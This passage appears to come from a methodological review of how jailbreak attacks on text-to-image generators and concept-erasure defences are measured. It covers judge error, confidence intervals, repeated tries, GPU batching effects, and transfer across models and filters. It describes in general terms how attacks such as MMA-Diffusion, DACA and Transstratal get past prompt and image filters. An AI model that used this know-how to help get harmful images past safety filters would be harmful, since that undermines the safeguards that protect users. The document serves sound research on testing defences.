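The choice between these judges also changed the middle of the ranking. RECE came second of six erasure methods under ImageGuard but fifth under NudeNet. PAIR came first under both. However, the team had also used ImageGuard to select the nude pictures for training PAIR, so the team's main judge wasn't fully independent of the defence.

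### How accurate the judges are

*JailbreakDiffBench* tested seven image checkers on 11,439 pictures from ten image generators. Human annotators had labelled 5,439 of the pictures harmful and 6,000 harmless. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful pictures that a checker flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless pictures that it flags.

| Checker | Accuracy | TPR | FPR |
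|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 86.4% | 2.9% |
| Multihead Detector | 75.7% | 53.5% | 4.2% |
| Multihead Detector, fine-tuned | 75.4% | 54.7% | 5.8% |
| LlavaGuard | 72.8% | 44.9% | 4.1% |
| Q16 | 68.6% | 41.0% | 6.4% |
| Azure Image Moderation | 62.6% | 21.4% | 0.1% |
| OpenAI Omni-Moderation | 54.2% | 4.0% | 0.3% |

Labeling every picture harmless would be right 52.5% of the time, and OpenAI's moderation tool did barely better than that. NudeNet was not in the test. The pictures covered many kinds of harm, so a tool built mainly for one kind would score badly even if it detected that kind well.

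Some of the weaker checkers might improve with a lower threshold. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a checker gives a random harmful picture a higher score than a random harmless one. The Multihead Detector has an AUROC of 0.87, so it separates harmful from harmless pictures better than its TPR suggests. OpenAI's tool has an AUROC of 0.50, the same as guessing, so a different threshold would not have helped much.

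The benchmark's attack tests use GPT-4o as the judge, and human annotators then verified the results. In all 35 combinations of attack and model, the human-verified success rate was either the same as GPT-4o's or lower by at most half a percentage point, which is two prompts out of 400. GPT-4o missed 14% of harmful pictures in the accuracy test, so annotators who looked at every picture should probably have found a few extra successes. They may have checked only the pictures that GPT-4o had flagged, which would catch false alarms but not missed successes.

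### Correcting for judge error

The earlier formula for judge error, with the TPR as t and the FPR as f, shows how far these checkers can distort a success rate. Take the Multihead Detector, with a TPR of 53.52% and an FPR of 4.18%. If half of all attacks really succeed, it reports

0.50 × 53.52% + 0.50 × 4.18% ≈ 29%

If only 5% succeed, it reports

0.05 × 53.52% + 0.95 × 4.18% ≈ 6.6%

The same detector therefore makes a weak defence look much stronger than it is and a strong one look slightly weaker. Its two kinds of error cancel out when the true attack success rate is about 8%. With a perfect defence, it would still report a success rate of about 4%.

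Solving the formula for the true success rate, p, gives the correction:

p = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The correction turns an observed rate of 29% back into 50%. It also magnifies chance variation, because it divides by the difference between TPR and FPR, which is 0.49 here. With 142 prompts, the 95% margin of error is about 7 points either way for the observed rate and about 15 for the corrected rate. Uncertainty about the TPR and FPR themselves would widen the corrected margin further.

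### When the correction fails

The correction works only if the judge has the same error rates on the attacked pictures as on the pictures used to measure its accuracy. Applying LlavaGuard's error rates from *JailbreakDiffBench* to the FLUX results in *TEA* gives impossible estimates of the true success rate. For Ring-A-Bell on the undefended model, the formula turns the observed 46.8% into 105%. For MMA-Diffusion on the defended model, it turns 0.3% into −9%. LlavaGuard must have had different error rates on nudity in FLUX pictures than on the benchmark's mixture of harms and models.

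Error rates can also change when only the prompts change. NudeNet flagged 1.7% of *VisualErase*'s cases on plain prompts and 30.5% under UnlearnDiffAtk, but the stricter rule found no explicit anatomy in either set. If the stricter rule is right, the attack raised NudeNet's false positive rate from 1.7% to 30.5% on the same model. Part of the rise may come from the counting, since an attacked case counts if either the ordinary or the attacked picture is positive. A researcher who measured the FPR on plain prompts and assumed a TPR of 90% would get a true success rate of about 33% from the correction, instead of zero.

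An attack can raise its measured success rate by producing odd pictures that happen to trigger the detector. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* that a high success rate "can result from fooling the concept detector", so they also measure how well each picture matches the original request.

A filter in front of the judge creates the opposite problem. The harmful pictures that reach the judge are the ones the filter missed, and a judge similar to the filter will probably miss many of them too. If the same program did both jobs with the same threshold, the success rate would always be zero, however many harmful pictures got through. *JailbreakDiffBench* avoids this by using the Multihead Detector as the filter and GPT-4o as the judge.

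A safer method is to have people label a random sample of pictures from each combination of attack and defence, including pictures that the judge did not flag. Let r be the share of pictures that the judge flagged, a the share of flagged pictures that people find harmful, and b the share of unflagged pictures that people find harmful. Then

p = r × a + (1 − r) × b

Suppose the judge flags 30% of pictures, and people find half of those and 5% of the rest harmful. The attack's estimated success rate is 15% + 3.5% = 18.5%. This method doesn't use error rates measured on other pictures, but labelling 200 pictures for each combination of nine defences and seven attacks would require 12,600 labels.

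### Prompts that ask for nothing harmful

Even a perfect judge cannot fix a test whose prompts don't ask for anything harmful. Annotators for *JailbreakDiffBench* reclassified 36.3% of I2P prompts as safe or irrelevant and another 35.1% as copyright problems, a category that the original labels did not include. They found that only 122 prompts (2.6%) asked for sexual content, compared with 17.7% under the original labels.

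The share of prompts that the annotators rejected as safe or irrelevant varied widely among the other sources. They rejected 371 of 500 prompts from the forum 4chan, but none of the 200 in NSFW-200.

The annotators judged only the text of the prompts, and a harmless request can still produce a nude image. One of the I2P prompts that Kim and colleagues used to test nudity erasure describes its main figure as fully clothed. Such prompts are more useful for measuring how often a model produces nudity that nobody requested than for measuring attacks.

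*T2I-RiskyPrompt* is an attempt to build a better set. Zhang and colleagues collected 12,251 prompts, had GPT-4o rewrite them more clearly and removed near-duplicates. They generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, and people discarded every prompt whose pictures lacked the intended harmful content. This left 6,432 prompts in 14 categories, from explicit pornography to company logos. In their comparison, 74% of the pictures generated from these prompts were risky, against 32% for I2P.

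Prompts were included only if they worked on Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX, which may bias a ranking of the models. Stable Diffusion 3 has the highest average risk of the eight models tested, at 92%. Selection probably isn't the whole explanation for the ranking, since HiDream reaches 90% and Stable Diffusion 1.4 only 79%, and neither was used to select the prompts.

The team also described what makes each prompt's pictures risky, such as a recognisable politician or a masked man looting jewellery. A small vision-language model acts as the judge, checking whether the new picture contains what the description mentions. Its average accuracy is 91.8%, well above that of the existing detectors the team tested. Checking for a described harm is much easier than deciding whether a picture is harmful in general, but the judge looks only for that harm. If a safeguard replaced the looting with a bloody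 fight, the judge could count the picture as safe.

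## Seeds, repeated attempts and hardware

An attack's success rate would vary between tests even if the judge never made a mistake. Another group might choose different prompts or start the images from different noise, and its hardware might produce a slightly different image from the same prompt and noise. A single published rate combines these effects, although each needs a different remedy.

### What a few prompts can show

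A 95% confidence interval is a range of true success rates that fit the observed result reasonably well. The exact version for counts excludes a true rate if it would produce a result at least as low as the observed one less than 2.5% of the time, or one at least as high less than 2.5% of the time. If none of N independent prompts succeeds, the upper limit p is the solution of

(1 − p)^N = 0.025

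For ten prompts, p is 31%. The table gives intervals for some leaderboard entries, using the prompt counts that their rates suggest.

| Entry | Successes | Rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eval-Unlearn, Ring-A-Bell: eight methods | 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 31% |
| Eval-Unlearn, Ring-A-Bell: Concept Ablation | 2 of 10 | 20% | 3% to 56% |
| Eval-Unlearn, MMA-Diffusion: four methods | 0 of 12 | 0% | 0% to 26% |
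| Eval-Unlearn, MMA-Diffusion: CoGFD and Concept Ablation | 6 of 12 | 50% | 21% to 79% |
| Eval-Unlearn, I2P: four methods | 0 of 50 | 0% | 0% to 7% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk, nudity: AdvUnlearn | 30 of 142 | 21% | 15% to 29% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk, nudity: ESD | 108 of 142 | 76% | 68% to 83% |

The results in Eval-Unlearn's Ring-A-Bell column are too close to distinguish even the best method from the worst. If two equally robust methods let through two prompts between them, both successful attacks would be against the same method 47% of the time. The MMA-Diffusion results distinguish the best and worst methods a little better, since a split of zero against six would happen by chance only about 1.4% of the time.

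The prompt counts for Eval-Unlearn are still inferred, and they don't match the software's defaults. According to eval-learn's *ASR I2P* page, the test loads up to 500 prompts unless the user sets another limit, and the default for Ring-A-Bell is the same. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) describes the software and the leaderboard but reports no prompt counts, confidence intervals or repeated seeds. The best evidence that REAL Lab used fewer prompts than the default is the published rates. With 500 prompts, about half of all rates would round to an odd percentage, so there would be about a 1 in 256 chance that all eight of the non-zero I2P rates REAL Lab lists would be even, as they are.

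Twelve MMA-Diffusion prompts may also be worth less than twelve independent tests. By default, eval-learn's version of the attack by Yang and colleagues starts from five requests for nudity and computes three adversarial prompts for each. That would make 15, so REAL Lab must have changed something, perhaps by using four requests. Prompts that come from the same request tend to succeed or fail together. If m prompts share each request and their results have a correlation of ρ, then N prompts carry about as much information as

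N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With three prompts per request and a correlation of 0.5, twelve prompts are worth six.

These intervals also depend on treating the prompts as a random sample from a larger set. *CE-SDWV* (2025), a paper on another erasure method, describes the 142 prompts in UnlearnDiffAtk's nudity test as I2P prompts with a NudeNet score above 0.75. The interval of 15% to 29% for AdvUnlearn therefore applies, at best, to further prompts that produce equally obvious nudity, and is a poor guide to ordinary users' requests. Someone interested only in these 142 prompts doesn't need to allow for the sampling of prompts, but still has to allow for variation between seeds.

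### Comparing defences on the same prompts

Two defences can differ in robustness even if their confidence intervals overlap. When both face the same prompts, McNemar's test gives a stronger comparison. It uses only the prompts on which their results differ. If the defences are equally robust, each of those prompts is equally likely to favour either one.

In an invented example, an attack succeeds on 40 of 100 prompts against defence A and on 30 of the same 100 against defence B. A test that ignores this pairing finds that chance would produce a gap at least this large about 14% of the time. If 28 prompts defeat both defences, 12 defeat only A and 2 defeat only B, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 only 1.3% of the time, which is good evidence that B is more robust. If instead 10 prompts defeat both, 30 only A and 20 only B, the probability is 20%. The success rates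 are the same in both cases, so readers can't tell the cases apart without the result for each prompt.

Sometimes the totals alone show that a gap is weak evidence. On UnlearnDiffAtk, the attack succeeded on 108 prompts against ESD and 113 against UCE. At best for ESD, UCE failed on the same 108 prompts and five more. Even then, if the two methods were equally robust, a five-to-zero split in either direction would have a probability of 6%, just above the usual 5% threshold.

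Eval-Unlearn's software, eval-learn, already records much of the data a paired test needs. For I2P and MMA-Diffusion, its results file lists which images the judge flagged, but for Ring-A-Bell it gives only totals. eval-learn also recommends computing adversarial prompts once and sharing them between erasure methods, because the search takes a lot of computation. This is sensible for Ring-A-Bell, but the recommendation also covers P4D, whose strength comes from searching against the particular defence. Sharing P4D's prompts makes the comparison tidier but turns an adaptive attack into a fixed one. Researchers can avoid this by running a fresh search against each defence and pairing the results by original request.

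### One try or many

Many success rates allow one try per prompt, but an attacker can simply ask again. Let pᵢ be the chance that one try with prompt i succeeds. If tries are independent, the share of N prompts expected to succeed at least once in K tries is

ASR@K = (1/N) Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^K]

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses the same idea for text. It notes that an attack success rate (ASR) given without a suffix usually means ASR@1, the rate for a single attempt. It models how the chance of success varies between prompts with a beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1 and can take many shapes.

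The columns describe hypothetical defences that each fail on 10% of images. In the first column, every prompt has a 10% chance of success on every try. In the last, a tenth of the prompts always succeed and the rest never do. The middle column assumes that the prompts' chances of success follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 9, which gives an ASR@K of K / (K + 9).

| Tries per prompt (K) | Every prompt has a 10% chance | Chances vary around 10% | A tenth of prompts always succeed |
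|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 36% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 53% | 10% |
| 25 | 93% | 74% | 10% |

The defences tie at one try but are far apart at ten. The order can also reverse. A defence that always fails on the same 15% of prompts, and never on the others, looks worse than the first defence at one try (15% against 10%) but better at two (15% against 19%) and beyond. Both rankings are correct, so the choice of K depends on the risk. A company worried about accidental nudity from single requests would care about K = 1, while one worried about persistent users would want a larger K, matched to the number of tries it allows before it suspends an account.

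Published figures for image generators seem to show such a reversal. Wizwand's *Adversarial NSFW Image Generation on Average (Q16, MHSC, SC) calculated (test)*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists MMA-Diffusion at 4.92% and plain I2P prompts at 5.34% under "ASR-1". MMA-Diffusion scores 59.66% and I2P 45.59% under "ASR-25". The page doesn't define these columns and is a secondary source for results from 2023, so the numbers should be treated with some caution. If the columns refer to one and 25 tries, the numbers fit the formula well. With equal chances for every prompt, 25 tries would have given about 72% for MMA-Diffusion and 75% for I2P. Both actual scores are lower, I2P's by much more, which suggests that its successes come from a smaller group of prompts that work often.

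Researchers don't have to generate a new set of images for each value of K. Suppose they have M stored images for a prompt, of which k are harmful. The probability that a random selection of K of them contains at least one harmful image is

1 − C(M − k, K) / C(M, K)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With two harmful images out of 25, a random ten contain at least one 65% of the time. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated attacks on language models, uses a calculation of this kind and adds another measure, the expected number of tries until the first success, which is (M + 1) / (k + 1). For the same 25 images that is 26/3, or between eight and nine tries.

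The calculation works for any stored outputs, but it describes an attacker's chances only if the attempts differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* fixed the prompt, the seed and the other settings in one part of its experiment, so its 100 attempts differed only through small numerical effects of how the server grouped requests. The paper recommends dividing the number of distinct responses by the number of attempts. For image generators, 25 pictures from one prompt and one seed are closer to a single attempt than to 25.

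A larger K also gives the judge more chances to mistake a harmless picture for a successful attack. The Multihead Detector wrongly flagged 4.18% of harmless pictures in *JailbreakDiffBench*. If its errors were independent across pictures, it would flag at least one picture in ten tries for 35% of prompts, even if a perfect defence made every picture harmless. Anyone who reports success within many tries should therefore have people check the flagged pictures.

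### How much the seed matters

A prompt's first success can be partly luck, and repeating successful prompts with new seeds is an easy way to tell these defences apart. In the defence where every prompt has a 10% chance, a prompt that has just succeeded will succeed again with a new seed only 10% of the time. In the defence where a tenth of prompts always work, it will succeed every time, and in the mixed case it will succeed 18% of the time. SneakyPrompt's stored prompts fall between the extremes, working 69% of the time against Stable Diffusion's image checker when the seed changed.

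For a fixed list of N prompts with one image each, the standard deviation of the success rate across seeds is

√[Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] / N

This variation is largest when every prompt has the same chance of success, and zero when each prompt always or never works. For an adaptive attack, pᵢ is the probability that the whole search succeeds, because the search for adversarial tokens also involves chance. If AdvUnlearn's true rate on UnlearnDiffAtk's nudity prompts is 21%, new seeds would typically move the result by no more than about 3.4 percentage points. With ten prompts and a true rate of 10%, the limit is 9.5 points. The exact intervals above already include this variation if each prompt has its own seed, because drawing new prompts normally means drawing new noise.

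Generating more images per prompt reduces only the uncertainty that comes from the seed. In the mixed case, 100 prompts with one image each give a standard error of 3.0 points. Generating ten images for each prompt reduces it to 1.3 points, while using 1,000 different prompts with one image each reduces it to 0.9. If each prompt either always works or never works, extra images per prompt don't reduce the standard error at all. For a fixed number of images, it is better to use more prompts with one image each, unless the aim is to estimate success within K tries, which requires several images per prompt.

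Attack papers differ in how they repeat tests. *Groot* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack that uses a language model to rewrite prompts. It repeated each experiment five times, with a limit of ten minutes per run for each adversarial prompt, and reported a single headline success rate of 93.66%. Five runs can show how much a rate varies only if the paper gives the spread. Counting a prompt as a success if any of the five runs works would instead measure success within five tries. For its attacks on embeddings, *Rethinking the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure and a New Method* (2025) made 500 adversarial embeddings with each attack method and generated one image from each. The sample is large, but one image per embedding can't show which embeddings would work again with new noise.

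Some test programs fix the seed for each prompt. RamailoTech's *Description of Evaluation Configuration Parameters*, part of the documentation for an AdvUnlearn implementation, specifies a file that lists each prompt and its evaluation seed. Every defence therefore starts from the same noise, which makes a paired comparison more precise, but rerunning the test does not show how the result would change with other seeds.

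ESD's results on the UnlearnDiffAtk leaderboard differ from those in the AdvUnlearn paper by four prompts for nudity and six for tench. Seeds and the random parts of the search could also explain these differences, but a different checkpoint could explain them just as well.

### The same seed, a different picture

Conde, Qi and colleagues showed in *Reproducible by Seed?* (November 2026) that using the same prompt and seed usually isn't enough to reproduce an image. They tested four diffusion models (SDXL, Qwen-Image-2.1, FLUX 3 Klein and HiDream-O1) and two autoregressive ones (Emu3.5 and Janus-Pro-7B) on three types of Nvidia GPU (the RTX A6000, the RTX 6000 Ada and the H100 NVL). They also varied the precision, using two 16-bit number formats (fp16 and bf16) and two 8-bit ones (int8 and fp8). Not every model ran in every combination.

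The team generated each picture twice on its own, then once as part of a batch, usually of eight prompts. Services batch prompts this way to save time. A final "replay" run repeated a batch exactly. Every repeated solo run and every replay matched the original bit for bit, but the batched picture almost always differed from the solo one.

Conde and colleagues measured the differences with SSIM, which compares local structure and equals 1 for identical pictures, and LPIPS, which estimates how different two pictures look to a person and equals 0 for identical ones. The table compares batched pictures with solo ones, using averages from the runs with 100 prompts.

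| Model | Precision | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiDream-O1 | bf16 or int8 | 1.000 | 0 |
| FLUX 3 Klein | bf16 or int8 | 0.999 | about 0 |
| FLUX 3 Klein | fp8 | 0.893 | 0.045 |
| SDXL | bf16 | 0.876 | 0.072 |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | bf16 | 0.875 | 0.088 |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | fp8 | 0.863 | 0.092 |
| HiDream-O1 | fp8 | 0.686 | 0.176 |
| Emu3.5 | bf16 | 0.598 | 0.296 |
| Emu3.5 | int8 | 0.597 | 0.307 |
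| Janus-Pro-7B (greedy, RTX 6000 Ada) | bf16 | 0.418 | 0.367 |

Batching changed the images in every case except HiDream-O1 in bf16 and int8. SDXL's images changed less in fp16, with an SSIM of about 0.98, than in bf16. The paper's abstract gives 0.96 to 0.98 for a diffusion model in bf16, which doesn't match its detailed results for SDXL. The abstract's most extreme figure, an SSIM of 0.229 for Janus-Pro, comes from only ten prompts. With 100 prompts, the SSIM was 0.418, which still indicates very different images.

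Most of the difference came from using a batch at all. Going from 8 to 32 pictures lowered Qwen-Image's SSIM in bf16 only from 0.875 to 0.853. In a separate test with Janus-Pro, changing the other seven prompts in the batch and the target's position among them left the target picture exactly the same.

Changing the GPU also changed the images. The next table compares this effect with the effect of batching, using average LPIPS. The GPU column compares images from an RTX A6000 with images from an RTX 6000 Ada.

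| Model and precision | Batched against solo | One GPU against the other |
|---|---|---|
| HiDream-O1, bf16 | 0 | 0.050 |
| FLUX 3 Klein, bf16 | about 0 | 0.139 |
| SDXL, fp16 | 0.013 | 0.008 |
| Qwen-Image-2.1, bf16 | 0.062 to 0.069 | 0.019 |
| Janus-Pro-7B, bf16, greedy | 0.347 to 0.367 | 0.355 |

The comparison between GPU and batch effects is most direct for Qwen-Image, where the team matched the results prompt by prompt. On the RTX 6000 Ada, the GPU effect was smaller than the batch effect by 0.049 (95% interval 0.036 to 0.064). For HiDream-O1 and FLUX 3 Klein, the GPU effect was larger, but the batch results come from separate runs on an H100. A model whose results are unaffected by batching may therefore still give different results on another GPU.

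### Why the pictures change

Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. In bf16, whole numbers above 256 are two apart. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258:

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258

A GPU splits long sums into parts and adds the parts together. How it splits them can depend on the type of GPU and on the size of the arrays, which depends on how many pictures it is processing. An exact rerun splits every sum the same way, which would explain why the replays matched perfectly.

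Conde and colleagues traced the first difference to a normalisation step in Janus-Pro and to a convolution (a weighted sum over neighbouring points) in SDXL. In fp8, Qwen-Image used one scaling factor for the whole batch, so the images directly affected each other's rounding. The initial differences were tiny. When the team tested the Janus-Pro step alone on an H100, batching changed the output at only one of 62 positions, in 11 of 8,192 numbers, by at most 0.001.

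The researchers hypothesise that autoregressive models may be more sensitive because they choose one image token after another. If a rounding difference changes one token, every later choice starts from a different context. A diffusion model updates the whole latent at each step, which may dampen small errors. Correcting three kinds of operation together removed all 576 token mismatches in one Janus-Pro picture, which supports the hypothesis, but no single correction made a whole model independent of batching.

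### What this could do to a success rate

Conde and colleagues did not measure attack success, so the effect of batching and hardware on ASR is an open question. They mostly used prompts for fine patterns, simple scenes and displays with digits, partly because small errors would be easy to see. Most of the changed pictures were as good as the originals, although Qwen-Image drew the wrong digits on a scoreboard in a batch after drawing them correctly when the prompt was run alone. A picture of a person could well change less than a fine grid, and a judge might not detect the change.

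Eval-Unlearn's software runs in batches and in fp16, according to Mansi and colleagues, and most of its methods start from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The study did not include that model, but SDXL, the closest relative it did include, changed little in fp16. Uncertainty from using only ten or twelve prompts is therefore probably a much bigger problem for that leaderboard than batching. For an autoregressive model, batching could amount to drawing a new seed. That would add no more chance variation than new seeds do, unless batching also made harmful pictures systematically more or less likely.

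Individual attacks are harder to reproduce than average results. An adversarial prompt found with one seed on one GPU may depend on details of that particular picture, and a gradient search on another GPU may end with different tokens. Researchers who want repeatable pictures can generate them one at a time. This takes longer, but it gave exact repeats on the same GPU for every model and precision in the study. They would still need to report the GPU, precision and batch size.

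Researchers could measure the effect of batching on attacks fairly simply by generating pictures from the same adversarial prompts and seeds, alone and in batches, and counting how many verdicts change in each direction. If 20 prompts out of 1,000 changed from success to failure and another 20 changed the other way, the success rate would be the same, but 40 individual results would not have been reproduced.

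## Changing the model, the filters or the version

Researchers often treat an attack result as evidence about systems they did not test. A prompt that works against Stable Diffusion 1.5 might also work against that model with a better filter, against FLUX, or against a later version of an online service. How well the attack transfers depends on which part of the system changes, and changing the filter can matter far more than changing the model.

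### Seven models behind the same filters

*JailbreakDiffBench* kept the filters fixed and changed the model. It used 400 harmful prompts, 50 from each of eight categories, and left out copyright because annotators would have struggled to check the results. GPT-4o-mini checked the prompts, the Multihead Detector checked the images, and GPT-4o was the judge. The paper lists nine models but gives results for seven, omitting Stable Diffusion 2 and 3.5 Large. The table shows attack success rates, and its last two columns average the published rates over the five attacks.

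| Model | SneakyPrompt | MMA-Diffusion | PGJ | DACA | Ring-A-Bell | Average ASR | Average bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 7.00% | 4.75% | 5.75% | 8.25% | 0.50% | 5.25% | 24.20% |
| SDXL 0.9 | 6.75% | 5.00% | 3.50% | 4.75% | 0.75% | 4.15% | 23.40% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 8.00% | 5.25% | 4.25% | 6.00% | 0.50% | 4.80% | 24.10% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 7.50% | 4.75% | 6.00% | 7.50% | 0.50% | 5.25% | 23.50% |
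| HunyuanDiT 1.2 Distilled | 8.25% | 4.25% | 1.75% | 7.00% | 0.75% | 4.40% | 24.55% |
| CogView3 Plus | 8.25% | 5.00% | 3.25% | 6.50% | 0.75% | 4.75% | 24.25% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 8.25% | 4.25% | 3.25% | 4.75% | 0.75% | 4.25% | 23.60% |

DACA got 54% to 58.5% of its prompts past both filters and PGJ got about half past, but no attack succeeded on more than 8.25% of prompts (33 of 400). Most of the pictures that got through were harmless. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, GPT-4o classified only 33 of DACA's 228 delivered pictures as harmful. The image checker also removed some harmful pictures. If it caught 53.5% of them, as in the benchmark's accuracy test, DACA would have produced harmful pictures for about 18% of prompts without the checker.

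Changing the model moved each attack's success rate by a few percentage points at most, and one point is only four prompts. Depending on the model, SneakyPrompt succeeded on 27 to 33 prompts, MMA-Diffusion on 17 to 21, and Ring-A-Bell on two or three. PGJ varied most, from 7 successes on HunyuanDiT to 24 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Even if no PGJ prompt worked on both models, chance would produce such an uneven split only about 0.3% of the time. But this is the largest of 105 gaps between two models under the same attack, so it is weaker evidence of a real difference than if it were the only comparison.

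Small differences behind a strict filter don't show that the models are equally safe. Let c be the share of adversarial prompts that the prompt checker allows, and h the share of those prompts for which the model produces a harmful picture that passes the image checker. Then

ASR = c × h

If c is 10%, a model with h = 60% has a success rate of 6% and one with h = 20% has a rate of 2%, so the filter shrinks a 40-point difference to 4 points. So few MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell prompts got through that the experiment could hardly have detected a difference between models.

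In the published results, the bypass rate equals the success rate on every model for SneakyPrompt, MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell, so GPT-4o must have judged all 367 of their delivered pictures harmful. For PGJ and DACA, it judged fewer than 15% of delivered pictures harmful on every model. The first three attacks may produce only harmful pictures when they get through, or the benchmark may have counted their bypasses differently.

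### Are older models easier to attack?

*JailbreakDiffBench* concludes that Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL 0.9 "tend to be more vulnerable" than newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, citing their higher bypass rates. Its results contradict this for SDXL, which has the lowest average bypass rate and success rate of the seven models. Four of the five attacks had a lower bypass rate on SDXL than on Large Turbo, and the fifth, Ring-A-Bell, had a higher one by only one prompt.

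The claim is more plausible for Stable Diffusion 1.5. It ties with the much newer 3.5 Medium for the highest average success rate, and after human verification it leads by three successes out of 2,000 attempts. It ranks third on average bypass rate. Age seems to predict very little, since two old models are at opposite ends of the table.

A newer model may help an attacker, because it follows indirect descriptions better. *When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability* (2025) built a simulated image service and attacked it over several turns of conversation. When FLUX replaced Stable Diffusion 3.5 in that service, the success rate for reused prompts rose by 4.0%. *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models* (2025) took prompts made against Stable Diffusion 1.4 and ran them on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX behind the same filters. The success rate instead fell slightly, but stayed above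 50%. The paper attributes the drop to differences in how well the models infer what a metaphor stands for.

### Changing the filters

The prompt checker has a much larger effect. *JailbreakDiffBench* ran MMA-Diffusion's adversarial prompts through a range of checkers, along with a cleaned version of those prompts from the MMA-Diffusion dataset, which leaves out strings that are not dictionary words. The table gives the share of these prompts each checker allowed and the share of harmless prompts it wrongly blocked.

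| Prompt checker | MMA-Diffusion prompts allowed | Cleaned prompts allowed | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 86.8% | 86.4% | 1.6% |
| Azure Text Moderation | 37.0% | 42.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI Omni-Moderation | 29.3% | 30.5% | 0.1% |
| NSFW-Text-Classifier | 1.9% | 6.3% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.5% | 12.1% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 12.5% | 54.8% |

Replacing the word list with GPT-4o-mini cuts the share of MMA-Diffusion prompts that get through from 87% to 1.5%, but GPT-4o-mini also blocks about one in seven harmless prompts. Removing the gibberish from MMA-Diffusion's prompts makes them eight times as likely to pass GPT-4o-mini, so the attack does poorly partly because its prompts are conspicuous. The benchmark used only one pair of filters in its full attack experiment, so these figures cover only the text stage, before any image is generated.

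A different set-up can also change the ranking of attacks. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (Mustafa, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lists results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 under three image classifiers and does not mention a language model that screens prompts. Under one of these classifiers, the Multihead Detector, MMA-Diffusion scores 55.5%, Ring-A-Bell 20.0% and SneakyPrompt 16.8% with one image per prompt. In *JailbreakDiffBench*, SneakyPrompt scores highest of the three at 7.0%, followed by MMA-Diffusion at 4.75% and Ring-A-Bell at 0.5%. The prompts and judges also differed, but *JailbreakDiffBench*'s prompt checker is probably the main reason for the gap.

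How well Ring-A-Bell works depends on the type of safeguard. It often works well on models that have had a concept erased but is almost useless against GPT-4o-mini. *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling* (2025) reports the same pattern from tests on nineteen systems, in which Ring-A-Bell did well against defences that remove a concept but failed to get past safety checkers.

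Attackers can achieve much higher success rates against layered filters than the low rates in *JailbreakDiffBench*. *Transstratal Adversarial Attack* uses a language model to propose prompts and a genetic search to refine them against all the layers at once, and reports an average success rate of 85.6% across 14 models and 17 safety modules. Searching against the whole system is much more effective than reusing prompts made for a different system.

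### Prompts that work on many systems

*RT2I-Bench* (Glentis, Tsaknakis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adversarial prompts carry over from one system to another. The most effective attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time on most of the models tested. The paper also collects prompts that work across a wide range of systems, of which 1,439 produce a wrong or attacker-chosen picture and 173 produce a toxic one.

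Only about 11% of those prompts concern harmful content, so the 60% figure isn't a rate of harmful pictures. An attack that makes a model draw a dog when the user asked for a cat counts as a success in this benchmark, though no safety filter is meant to block it. The team also chose the prompts because they worked on many systems, so the results show that widely transferable prompts exist, but not how often a prompt that works on one system will work on another.

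Older attacks can do little better than plain requests on recent commercial systems. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) tested seven such systems, including GPT Image 1.5 and Seedream 4.5, on requests to draw harmful text inside a picture. On one set of requests, plain wording worked 24% to 34% of the time. SneakyPrompt and DACA improved on this by at most six points, which is consistent with three requests out of 50. Both attacks target forbidden scenes rather than forbidden text, so this was a hard test for them. The paper's own attack, made for the task, succeeded on 42% of requests with GPT Image 1 and 82% with Hunyuan 3.0, so a strong attack's success rate can depend heavily on the system tested.

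### Why a prompt can fail on another text encoder

Some attacks search for a string of tokens whose embedding is close to that of a forbidden request. If f is the text encoder used in the search, p the adversarial prompt and e the target embedding, the attack minimises

‖f(p) − e‖

If someone then uses p on a model with a different encoder, g, success depends on whether g(p) is close to what g produces for the forbidden request, which the search never tested. The encoder f may map a nonsense string close to the forbidden request only because of how it learned to handle rare tokens. The new encoder may also split the same text into different tokens. Prompts in ordinary language are more likely to work on the new model, because every text encoder learns to represent ordinary meaning.

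*Erased, But Not Forgotten* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) shows how much text encoders can differ. FLUX relies on Google's T5, which represents whole sentences, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 relies on CLIP, which is more sensitive to single words. The team used 50 sentence pairs from Ring-A-Bell to calculate the "nudity" direction in each encoder, then looked up the five words closest to it. In CLIP, all five described some state of undress. In T5, they were "matter", "taking", "according", "leader" and "discipline", so an attack that pushes a prompt along that direction finds no useful words.

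Searching on T5 directly is possible but slow. A prompt's T5 embedding can contain almost 18 times as many numbers as its CLIP embedding, and Jiang and colleagues say optimising a single prompt on FLUX can take more than 20 minutes.

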